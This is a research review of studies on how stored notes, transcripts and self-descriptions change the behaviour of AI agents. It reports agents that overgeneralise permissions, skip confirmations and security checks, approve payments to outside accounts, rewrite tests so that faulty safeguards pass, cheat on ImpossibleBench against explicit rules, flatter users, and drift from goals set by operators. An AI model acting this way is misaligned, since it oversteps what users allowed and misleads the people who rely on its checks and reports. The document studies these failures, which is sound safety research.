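In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents' memories from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks. They tested seven models with two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable sequences of steps from a fixed set of past tasks before the test. ReasoningBank, which raised success rates in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, keeps adding lessons as the agent works. With either system, the agent received the three most relevant notes at each step.

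The harmful tasks came from three collections. BrowserART contains 100 harmful requests to an agent that uses a web browser. Zhao and colleagues took another 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. SafeAgentBench supplied 269 hazardous instructions for a simulated household and 269 harmless ones for building the household memories. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely. The table shows the percentage of cases judged unsafe before and after the agent received notes from Agent Workflow Memory.

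| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
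| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The figure rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 points. Some of these increases are small, and a point on BrowserART is a single task, but the consistency is striking. With ReasoningBank, the rise came early and didn't reverse. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B began at about 52% on Agent-SafetyBench and was above 55% after more than 800 steps.

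*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a concurrent study that Zhao and colleagues mention, also found safety risks in agents that change through their own experience. It mainly described the behaviour, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked for its cause.

### The notes or the longer prompt

Notes make the prompt longer, and a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. To check whether length explained the rise in unsafe behaviour, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and expanded the agent's standing instructions until the prompt was as long as before. GPT-4o behaved unsafely on 37% of the BrowserART tasks without notes, 51% with notes from ReasoningBank, and 38% with the expanded instructions. Across the five models in this test, the notes raised the unsafe rate on BrowserART by 5 to 16 percentage points, while the expanded instructions raised it by at most 3. On the household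 tasks, the notes raised the rate by 2.6 to 8.9 points, while the effect of the expanded instructions ranged from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 2.2.

Length therefore explains little of the change. But GPT-4o wrote the padding by elaborating on the agent's instructions, with the aim of preserving their safety requirements, rather than by writing notes on an irrelevant subject. The comparison can't show whether the particular advice in the notes mattered or whether any record of past successes would have had the same effect.

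The notes also came with a short introduction that asked the agent to discuss, before planning, whether it wanted to use each one. The published example of a padded prompt contains no such request. An agent that starts by considering which tips would help with a task may skip the question of whether to do it. In one case, a household agent told to damage property went through its three notes, found them all useful and wrote a plan.

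Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen3-32B. The notes had a strong influence throughout the model's layers, while the padding's influence faded in the later ones. This is further evidence that the notes made the difference, but it doesn't show whether they acted as beliefs, goals or patterns to copy.

### Why the agents refused less

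Three annotators examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without notes and unsafely with them, and chose the main cause of each. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 45% of cases to notes that recommended a usually harmless action that was dangerous in that setting, such as switching something on. They attributed another 50% to notes that gave a general pattern for getting things done. In the other 5%, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly, so that it completed a task that formatting errors had blocked.

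On the household tasks, formatting accounted for 26.5% of GPT-4o's cases and 38.9% of Claude's. These cases probably reflect gains in know-how. An agent that tries to carry out a harmful instruction but can't write a valid plan looks safe, and a note that fixes the format lets it carry out the instruction without making it any more willing.

Most of the other cases involved advice about carrying out tasks. The published notes don't present any harmful outcome as a goal. Users requested those outcomes, and the notes changed how readily the agent accepted the requests. The number of notes also mattered. In the household setting, agents using Qwen3-14B behaved less safely when they retrieved seven or nine notes than when they retrieved one or three, although each note was harmless.

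The agent may treat each record of a completed task as a precedent for going ahead, and a further experiment supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues added memories from 50 harmful tasks to those from harmless work. When the added memories recorded only that the agent had carried out the tasks, unsafe behaviour kept rising. When they included refusals, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but GPT-4o succeeded on fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. Three other models showed the same trade-off.

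An agent that had come to care more about avoiding harm would have no reason to refuse harmless requests, unless it misjudged them. It seems more likely that records of acting make an agent act and records of refusing make it refuse, even when that response is inappropriate. The agent could be following a routine or acting on a belief about what the operator expects. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it included no case in which completing a task would be useless to everyone.

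### The scope of a lesson

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied how a lesson spreads beyond the occasion that justified it. They describe this with three sets of situations. If H is the agent's history, m is the note and π is the agent, then sc(H) is the lesson's scope, sc(m) contains the situations that the wording of the note covers, and sc_π(m) contains those in which the agent acts on the note. A note is too broad if

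sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

or in words, if it covers at least one situation for which the history gives no support.

Suppose the agent acts on the note in a situation x outside sc(H). If x is in sc(m), the agent has followed a note that was too broad. If x is not in sc(m), the note was narrow enough, but the agent extended its scope while reading it. Liang and colleagues call either case a "memory trap" when it leads to unsafe or unreliable behaviour.

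One example of the harm from omitting a condition is an agent that learns to act without checking in one situation, c₀. A full note records the action and the situation, and a shortened note records only the action. An agent that follows the full note exactly never acts wrongly. If it follows the shortened note, it acts wrongly in every other situation, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a later situation is not c₀. If nine in ten later tasks involve other situations, it acts wrongly on nine in ten, although the remembered action is still right in c₀.

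These formulas apply equally to beliefs, goals and routines. The set sc_π(m) records where the agent acts on a note and leaves out why.

In each experiment, an agent first had a harmless scripted interaction and wrote a note about it. The software then loaded the note into a fresh episode, under a heading calling it the agent's memory from earlier sessions. The new task lay outside the scope of the lesson, and the right response to it didn't depend on the note. In other runs, the agent had either no memory or the raw transcript of the earlier interaction. Liang and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and, less extensively, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In this report's terms, their permission notes express beliefs about what the user allows, their priority notes state a goal, and their test-repair notes contain know-how.

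### Permission to stop asking

The permission notes came from 20 small chores in a programmer's workspace, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". After one deletion, Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its note that the user did not want to be asked for confirmation before actions, and added "Just proceed."

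Liang and colleagues audited 599 of these notes, using a model to rate each user instruction and the resulting note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The note was broader than the instruction in 93.0% of cases, by 2.05 levels on average. Among the Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes contained a standing rule.

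A model rated the stakes of the tasks on a ten-point scale, and the median was 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. In 200 of the tasks, the agent could find a reason to consult the user before acting. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking in the 100 tasks from everyday life.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
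| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

All the notes came from programming work, but the rates on the 100 programming tasks were within 9 points of these. In one example, Sonnet 4.6 opened the settings for a large batch of payments and saw that the money would go to an outside account. It questioned the account in all ten runs without memory, but approved the payments in every run with the note about deletions.

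An overly broad belief about the user explains most of this. The prompt for the later tasks included an instruction to be careful with risky actions and to check with the user "when warranted", but an agent could take its note as evidence that this user never thinks a check is warranted. A new employee whose manager has snapped "stop asking me" might likewise fail to ask about a large invoice, and nobody would infer that the employee wanted the firm to lose money.

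The transcripts fit this explanation too. For most of the models, the same permission had less effect when the agent could see that it concerned an unimportant file, as we would expect if agents weigh evidence about the user's wishes. However, a note's breadth explains only part of the harm. Notes that the judge rated at the middle level or below still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Agents must therefore have applied some of the narrow notes to cases the notes didn't cover. They also did this with transcripts, especially when the task was to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of which was wrong. Liang and colleagues haven't yet explained why batches have this effect.

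In another 100 tasks, no user was available, and the agent could run an optional check that would have revealed a problem. Sonnet 4.6 with permission notes skipped the check in 66% of the programming tasks. This is harder to explain by a belief about permission, because someone who dislikes questions has no obvious reason to object to a check that doesn't involve him.

Some notes advised against safety checks because the agent had widened "don't ask me" to include them. However, one of Opus 4.7's notes contained the sentence "Still fine to do a quick pre-action safety check silently". With this note in its context, the agent removed a security step as its first action in all ten runs. It had followed part of the note and ignored the rest. Either a routine of acting at once or a broader belief that the user wants everything done quickly would explain this. But this is evidence from only one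 note, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations.

### A request for speed

To produce priority notes, the user included a phrase such as "you should prioritize speed here" when requesting the chore. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the priority to that chore. A judge model classified between 77% and 99% of each Claude model's notes as standing goals. Liang and colleagues conclude that memory "misgeneralizes goals".

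It is less clear whose goals these are. A note by Sonnet 4.6 records that the "User values speed" and prefers fast work to extra confirmation. Like the record that a user prefers DD/MM/YYYY dates, this describes the user's preference, so an agent can act on it without itself valuing speed. The note also implies permission to skip extra confirmation, which the user never gave. He had asked only for speed.

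Another test used the same note before a change to a login system that would let people in without proper verification. Without memory, the agent looked at the setting and warned the user in all ten runs. With the note, it made the change in all ten without opening the setting, so it never saw the warning there. This shows that the agent skipped a precaution for speed or out of habit, but not that it would accept a known danger to save time.

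GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, and 22% of its priority notes kept the priority tied to the original chore. These notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions by 12 to 22 percentage points in four comparisons, while transcripts of the same sessions kept the rate close to its level without memory. The user's words were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model had written them up.

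### Know-how for repairing tests

In this experiment, the agents repaired software tests that had gone out of date. The code under test was correct and locked, so the right fix was to update the test. After ten such jobs, the agents typically noted that the code was locked and that they should change the test when the two conflicted.

Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the locked code was faulty and the test correctly failed. The code was always a safeguard, such as a check on who may delete data. A careful agent would leave the failing test in place and report the fault. The table shows how often the agents instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

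| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The figures with notes come from six notes per model, each used many times, so another six might give rather different results. For example, Opus 4.8's rate fell from 41.2% after ten repair jobs to 17.8% after fifteen.

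In 79% of the altered tests, the agent had replaced the correct answer with the faulty one. Changing the answer in this way had been the right repair in the earlier jobs. The natural explanation is that the agent believed more than its evidence supported, because one of the notes described the locked code as the "source of truth". An agent that believes this has a good reason to change the test, even if its goals are the same as before.

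One agent running on Opus 4.7 changed the test for a permission check and, in the same reply, reported that the code had a real security bug. It therefore can't have believed the code was right, and it probably wasn't trying to hide the bug. It cited the usual pattern and the project's conventions, so it may have been following a routine or doing what it thought the owners wanted.

The repair notes also affected results on a harder test, ImpossibleBench, which consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so no honest solution can pass. The prompt forbids changing the tests and instructs the agent to stop if they are flawed. Notes from the ten repair jobs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. They raised the rate by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6.

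In these figures, Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached a 300-message limit as not cheating. Among runs that finished, Opus 4.7's cheating rate rose only from 88% to 95%, so its notes may have helped it finish more often without making it much more inclined to cheat. The rise for Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence of a change in inclination, because its rate rose from 60% to 95% even among finished runs.

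All of these models cheated in more than a quarter of runs without any notes, so they didn't need a note to make them aim to pass the tests. The notes gave them a method and perhaps a justification. In one task, an agent running on Sonnet 5 at first declined to change a test because its instructions forbade this. After two failed submissions, it cited the ten similar cases in its notes, described the prohibition as standard wording, and deleted part of the test.

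This agent broke an explicit rule, so it did not comply with the operator in the ordinary sense. It may have come to believe that the operator didn't mean the rule, or it may have wanted to pass the test and found a reason in its notes. The agent's own explanation supports the first possibility, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its action.

### Comparing the three kinds of note

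| Notes | Unsafe behaviour | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Acts without asking or checking | 66–81% | 35–58% |
| Priority | Acts without asking or checking | 51–72% | 13–28% |
| Test repair | Disables a correct test | 78% | 77% |

Without memory, the rates were below 1% for the tasks in the upper two rows and about 11% to 12% for the test repairs. The repair notes can't be ranked against the others because the agents faced different tasks. But the results show that know-how can be as disruptive as notes about what a user allows or values, so keeping all goals and permissions out of an agent's memory would not remove the danger.

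Permission and priority notes can be compared directly, since the agents used them on the same tasks. Priority notes did less harm in seven of the eight comparisons, even though a goal such as speed affects almost everything an agent does. A permission note concerns the step that would have prevented the harm, whereas an agent that values speed can still weigh it against other concerns and decide that asking a question is worth the delay.

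The exception was Sonnet 4.6 on programming tasks with an optional check, where it took unsafe actions 72% of the time with priority notes and 66% with permission notes. The check took time but didn't disturb anyone, so a note about speed was more relevant than one about questions. This suggests that the model responded to the notes' information about the user and didn't simply act faster after reading any note. The evidence is weak because Opus 4.7 didn't show the same reversal.

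Fable 5, which Liang and colleagues describe as the strongest of the models, barely changed in several of these tests. With permission notes it acted unsafely about 5% of the time, and its rate of cheating on ImpossibleBench went from 18% to 19%. But among finished runs, cheating rose from 22% to 34%. Also, when Fable 5 had notes on the faulty safeguards, a safety filter ended 39% of its sessions, and these were counted as safe. Excluding them raises its rate of unsafe behaviour in that test from 5.3% to 8.7%.

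Notes did change Fable 5's behavior in another experiment. Users complained that lenient feedback had let their mistakes through, and the agents wrote notes about giving strict criticism. The agents then reviewed 40 sound arguments. Fable 5 claimed to find a flaw in 54% of them, compared with 4% or less without notes. Sonnet 5 did so in 65% and Opus 4.7 in 60%.

Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Asked to choose the better of two poems, all five Claude models chose the user's weaker poem 26 to 35 points more often. They answered with a single letter, so the result doesn't show whether they thought the poem was better or merely wanted to be kind. The strict reviews look more like an overbroad belief or a routine of fault-finding, because inventing mistakes doesn't help a user who is tired of hidden ones and wants to hear about those that are real.

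### How a lesson changes kind when an agent writes it down

While writing, the agent turned a permission for one deletion into a general rule and a request to hurry into a trait of the user. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a related change, in which the content of a claim survives but its source disappears. They use the term "consolidation" for the step in which a system turns a history into stored memories.

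In one example, a user asks about a flight cancellation. A database search result mentions a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven, but he never confirms it. In a matching history, he states this himself. A system may store the same sentence, "The user's home city is Asterhaven," in both cases. An agent that later has to fill in the user's profile can't tell from this sentence whether he ever said so.

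Zhan and colleagues constructed 350 such pairs from customer-service conversations, covering seven ways a claim can gain authority it didn't have. Several of these ways change what kind of lesson the memory contains. The memory can record a procedure from an outside document as a standing rule, an option somebody suggested as the user's preference, or a course of action the assistant proposed as the user's decision. Similarly, if the purchasing agent read a recommendation of supplier B on a website, it could store the note "The user wants parts from supplier B".

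One study tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing systems, with each of seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 48 stored at least one claim with too much authority. The other stored none of the claims that lacked the user's approval. On average, the systems omitted 74.0% of these unapproved claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority, and stored 8.2% with their source intact. So about two thirds of the unapproved claims they stored had too much authority.

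When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim that the system had to store, 55.8% of the unapproved claims gained authority. When they also asked the writing model to preserve who had made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure dropped to 9.9%.

They then gave the memories to agents whose next task depended on the claim. The table shows how often the agents took the action with and without the user's authorisation.

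| Form of the memory | Not authorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source, plus the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without labels showing the source, the agents could only treat both cases alike, because the memories had the same wording. They treated the cases differently once the labels were added. When Zhan and colleagues had a model assign the labels automatically in a complete system, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, and the number of authorised tasks completed barely changed.

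Belief and compliance explain this result better than new goals do. Most of the agents stopped when a label showed that the user had never endorsed the claim. Agents that want to do what the user has authorised should stop then, whereas agents that had acquired the goal of acting on the claim would have had little reason to. The agents may have treated the labels partly as orders, though, because the researchers' policy says that an unendorsed memory can't authorise a protected action. And when the source appeared only in the sentence, the agents took four unauthorised actions in ten, so they often failed to use the information they had about authority.

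### Descriptions of the user

Some memories influence an agent even though they contain no rule, permission or procedure. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents short descriptions of a user's private life, then a professional task that required choosing a software tool's settings. For example, an agent with a memory that the user liked to skim novels might choose a "quick" data check over a "comprehensive" one when preparing to merge a large product catalogue.

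They wrote 105 scenarios of this sort about traits such as impatience, thrift and tolerance of risk. For each, they measured the share of important settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it had without memory. Across eight models, this share was between 5% and 12% with neutral memories, such as other everyday episodes of similar length, and between 38% and 83% with memories of the trait. The effect persisted when three existing memory systems stored and retrieved the descriptions. These systems often removed the personal context, turning a habit at home into a general instruction.

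The scenarios were worst cases because a model rewrote them over several attempts to produce the largest possible effect on GPT-5.2. The rates therefore don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The rewritten memories could also share words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues gave each task the memories from a different scenario about the same trait, with no words in common. The effect was still 85% as large in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% as large in GPT-5.4. Much of the drift in GPT-5.4 may have come from an association between words, which is closer to a routine than to a goal.

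The researchers also looked at the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.3 70B just before it chose a setting. They first recorded how this activity changed when the instructions explicitly told the model to favour, for example, speed. Memories about an impatient user shifted the activity in the same direction. When the researchers shifted the activity back, the model returned to the proper setting in 49 of 66 cases.

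Dabas and colleagues infer that the model treats a preference from private life as a general directive. The experiment shows that reporting a preference can have much the same effect inside a model as giving an order. But an explicit order to favour speed normally works because the model follows instructions, so the similarity could reflect compliance at least as easily as a new goal. The shared direction might also represent a belief that this user would choose the faster setting.

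Dabas and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to classify each memory as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. The share of worsened settings fell from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories, which makes a simple mistake about relevance less likely to be the whole explanation. The model may still have misclassified some memories, or they may have influenced its choice even after it set them aside. Each scenario ended with a single tool call, so an agent that had come to value speed could not have shown it by looking for another way to save time.

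## Whether a changed aim resists instructions and outlasts its note

Suppose the purchasing agent has favoured supplier B for a month, and its operator deletes the note "Order parts from supplier B". The agent would then go back to comparing delivery times whether or not the note had given it a goal, so the operator can't conclude from this that the note never did.

### What deleting a note can show

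An agent's action a depends on its weights θ, its instructions g, the current input x and its memory M. Let M₀ be the memory before the first episode. If the operator deletes every stored trace, the memory is M₀ again, so for the same input and instructions

P(a after deletion) = π_θ(a | x, M₀, g) = P(a before the first episode)

where P(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. Single orders may still differ, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but the probabilities are the same. This holds if the note worked as a belief about B's speed, and it also holds if the note made the agent want business for B. If a man forgot overnight that a football club existed, he would stop going to its matches, but that wouldn't show he had never been a fan.

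Tallam, who argues that an agent's description of itself can work as a constitution, acknowledges that one comparison in a planned larger study can have only one result. In one condition, the software will restore the agent's original self-description and clear its memory. The model's provider keeps nothing between calls, so the model will receive exactly the same text as if the description had never changed, and any difference will be random variation.

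Deleting the note can still show an operator that she has missed something. If the agent keeps favouring B, there may be a second copy of the note or a summary that repeats it. The agent may also have drafted a contract that makes leaving B expensive. The contract isn't part of the agent's memory, but it changes the input, so even an agent that had never heard of B might order from B to avoid the penalty.

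To learn more, a researcher has to leave some of the traces in place, or keep the note and give the agent an instruction that conflicts with it. An agent that favoured B only to please the operator should then stop. If the agent continues, that is evidence against simple obedience, but it doesn't establish that the agent wants B to get business, because a strong routine or a misunderstanding of the instruction could have the same effect.

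Two studies of simulated stock trading created conflicts of this kind. The agent's instructions conflicted with messages from other people and a record of earlier trades. All of this text stayed in the agent's context, and none of it was a stored note.

### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Their agent managed investments for a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The fast-growing stocks all had high emissions, so the agent couldn't serve both goals.

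Each quarter, the agent received market forecasts and could buy or sell stocks. It also received news and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that green investments were costing its members money. No message told the agent to change its goal. Appeals that described how the agent could help someone worked better than blunt demands.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the system prompt stated the goal only briefly, four models had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. With the profit goal, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o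 mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

Drift fell sharply when the prompt also told the agent that this was its "one and only goal". Some of the agents may therefore have yielded because they thought the fund would want them to weigh its investors' complaints. If so, they misunderstood what the fund wanted, and the clearer instruction corrected the mistake.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions on its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the first phase. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though in the most difficult conditions it was a little slow to sell the ones it already had.

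To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with one repeated token, a word or piece of a word, that filled the same amount of text. Most drift scores fell, so the distance between the instructions and the decision was not the main problem. Next, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The longer this meaningless history was, the more the agents failed to trade as instructed. An agent that stops trading because its earlier replies were gibberish is copying a pattern, as with a routine, rather than pursuing a rival goal. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

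### Taking over another agent's work

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models. They scored the agent's investments at each moment as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable − unsuitable) / total

where the three amounts are the money in stocks that fit the goal, the money in stocks that don't, and the whole budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in suitable stocks and 1 if all of it is in unsuitable ones. An agent with $8 million of its $10 million in suitable stocks scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Unlike the main 2025 score, this one returns to zero if the agent sells its bad investments.

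GPT-4o mini drifted from its profit goal over 30 quarters of pressure to give it up, while every newer model showed zero drift apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then took one of GPT-4o mini's drifted runs and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. The system prompt still told the agent to maximise profit, but the context contained a long series of green investments. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, continued the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

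In a second experiment, each model continued its own earlier work. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers replaced the system prompt with an instruction to minimise emissions, without announcing the change. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal was above 0.8 over the last ten quarters.

A third experiment used no pressure or earlier history. The agent received an instruction to maximise profit in its system prompt, then one to minimise emissions in the user message directly after it. The table compares the models in the three experiments. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer.

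| Model | Continuing GPT-4o mini's drift | New goal in the system prompt | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to profit | Switched | Followed the system prompt in 100% of runs |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to profit | Switched | Followed the system prompt in 100% of runs |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal | Third best at following the system prompt |
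| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Knew the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Inconsistent | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Knew the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched | Followed the system prompt more often than the standard version |

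Obedience to the system prompt doesn't fully explain these results, because a model's choice between two explicit instructions poorly predicted whether it would depart from the behavior in its history. Qwen3-235B was fairly good at following the system prompt when a user contradicted it, but it continued GPT-4o mini's drift and didn't adjust when its own instructions changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user over the system prompt, yet it switched as soon as the system prompt changed.

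### Drift without a new goal

Some of the drifting agents still seemed to have the right goal. In one version, the agent had to cut emissions first and pursue profit later. After the switch, one agent running on Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was "the sole objective". It called two low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had received "no explicit sell orders". It put its new money into the most profitable stock. Its drift score rose because it waited for permission to sell, and nothing it wrote suggests that it still wanted to cut emissions.

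When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini in that version of the task, they commonly bought profitable stocks with each quarter's new money but failed to sell the green ones. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. When it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. A longer record made recovery harder, as we would expect if agents copy what they have seen. But a longer first phase also left the new models with more unsuitable stock to sell, which could also have made recovery harder.

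The wording of the task also mattered. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to use its entire budget for the goal, including money already invested. GPT-5 mini recovered fully after taking over a drifting run when the prompt included this sentence, but often fell short when it didn't. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all with it. Since one sentence was enough to remove GPT-5 mini's shortfall, the shortfall seems to have come from uncertainty about what the operator had asked for.

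Other agents appear to have mistaken the record for the fund's policy. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, an agent running on Qwen3-235B praised a green investment for "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", although its system prompt told it to ignore emissions completely. It may have inferred the commitment from 30 quarters of trades and approving messages, in which case it was trying to serve the fund but was wrong about its policy. It may instead have adopted its predecessor's goal, which would lead to the same trades.

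In one run where the goal changed, the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared its portfolio with the new system prompt and wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It then planned to sell all its high-emission stocks. The earlier trades had been correct under the old prompt, but the agent could no longer see that prompt, so it regarded them as mistakes. The standard version continued to buy for profit. Menon and colleagues can't say whether the standard version failed to notice the new goal or noticed it and chose the old one.

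The results also depended on the task. In a second simulation, an agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. It was told to put insured patients first, but received messages about deaths and possible prosecutions as pressure to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also mention that models may favour one of the values for other reasons. A model trained to avoid harm might put the sickest first without having learned this from the record.

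Written lessons may not produce effects of this size. The agents had a full record of another agent's work in their context, while a lesson condenses such a record into a few lines. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, notes usually changed later behaviour more than transcripts did, so a note saying that the fund prefers green investments might be harder to overcome than 30 quarters of green trades. It might also be easier, because a single sentence gives the agent less to copy.

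### Restoring an old self-description

In Tallam's first experiment, replacing a careful self-description with a decisive one changed how GPT-4.1 mini handled five tasks. In two further conditions, the agent also had stored memories. In one of these, Tallam restored the careful description to see whether the earlier behaviour would return. The scores run from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current description |
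|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memories | Decisive | Present | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Careful | Present | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the careful description lowered the score for decisive style only from 7.0 to 5.4. Tallam divides the change that remained by the original change:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

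About two thirds of the change therefore survived, but the figure depends on the score used. The same calculation for thoroughness gives 3.0 / 3.2, or 0.94, so almost none of the lost thoroughness came back. The restored agent also matched its own description poorly, scoring 3.6.

The exact figures mean little because the test used five tasks, one model family and another language model as the judge. The judge also saw which self-description was active, which may have influenced its scores. The contents of the memories make the result even harder to interpret. While the decisive self-description was active, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted quick answers. One of them asked it to remember that for this team "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". The agent then decided whether to store these exchanges.

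The restored agent's description included an instruction to be careful, but it also had notes that its team disliked caution. An agent would give brisk answers whether it only wanted to please the team or had come to value decisiveness. The simplest explanation is that the agent was complying with the user, because her wishes were in its notes.

The edited description may not have affected the final result. A new agent with the careful description and the same memories would receive the same text as the restored agent and would answer the same way. The edit could have mattered only by changing what the agent stored in memory, for example by making it more willing to store requests for speed. To find out, Tallam would have needed another group of agents that received the five messages while the careful description was still active.

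### Memories with no preference in them

Tallam's second experiment avoided memories about speed. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten tasks, and a fixed set of 50 short questions and answers about software that Tallam had written in advance. Tallam used embeddings, rather than a model judge, to measure how far the answers differed in meaning from the control agent's.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
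|---|---|---|
| Edited description | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, with memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

For each task, Tallam divided the restored agent's distance from the control by that of the agent with both the edit and the memories. The ratio averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These averages look like even stronger evidence that the change persisted, but Tallam cautions that adding any text to the context might move the answers this far.

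The setup supports that caution, because the agents didn't write the 50 items, and the items were the same whatever the description. If only those items remained once the original description was restored, the agent kept no trace of the edit, and the items themselves must have changed its answers. GPT-4o mini's answers shrank from an average of 1,580 characters in the control condition to 575 in the restored one. Tallam thinks the short answers in memory encouraged short replies. If so, the agent was imitating a format rather than keeping a decisive character from the edit.

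Tallam's planned study includes a condition with neutral filler text as long as the memories. If the filler changes the agent's answers as much as the memories do, the length of the context is probably responsible. A difference between their effects would show that the memories' contents matter, but showing that the memories had given the agent an aim would take further evidence.

### What agents say and what they do

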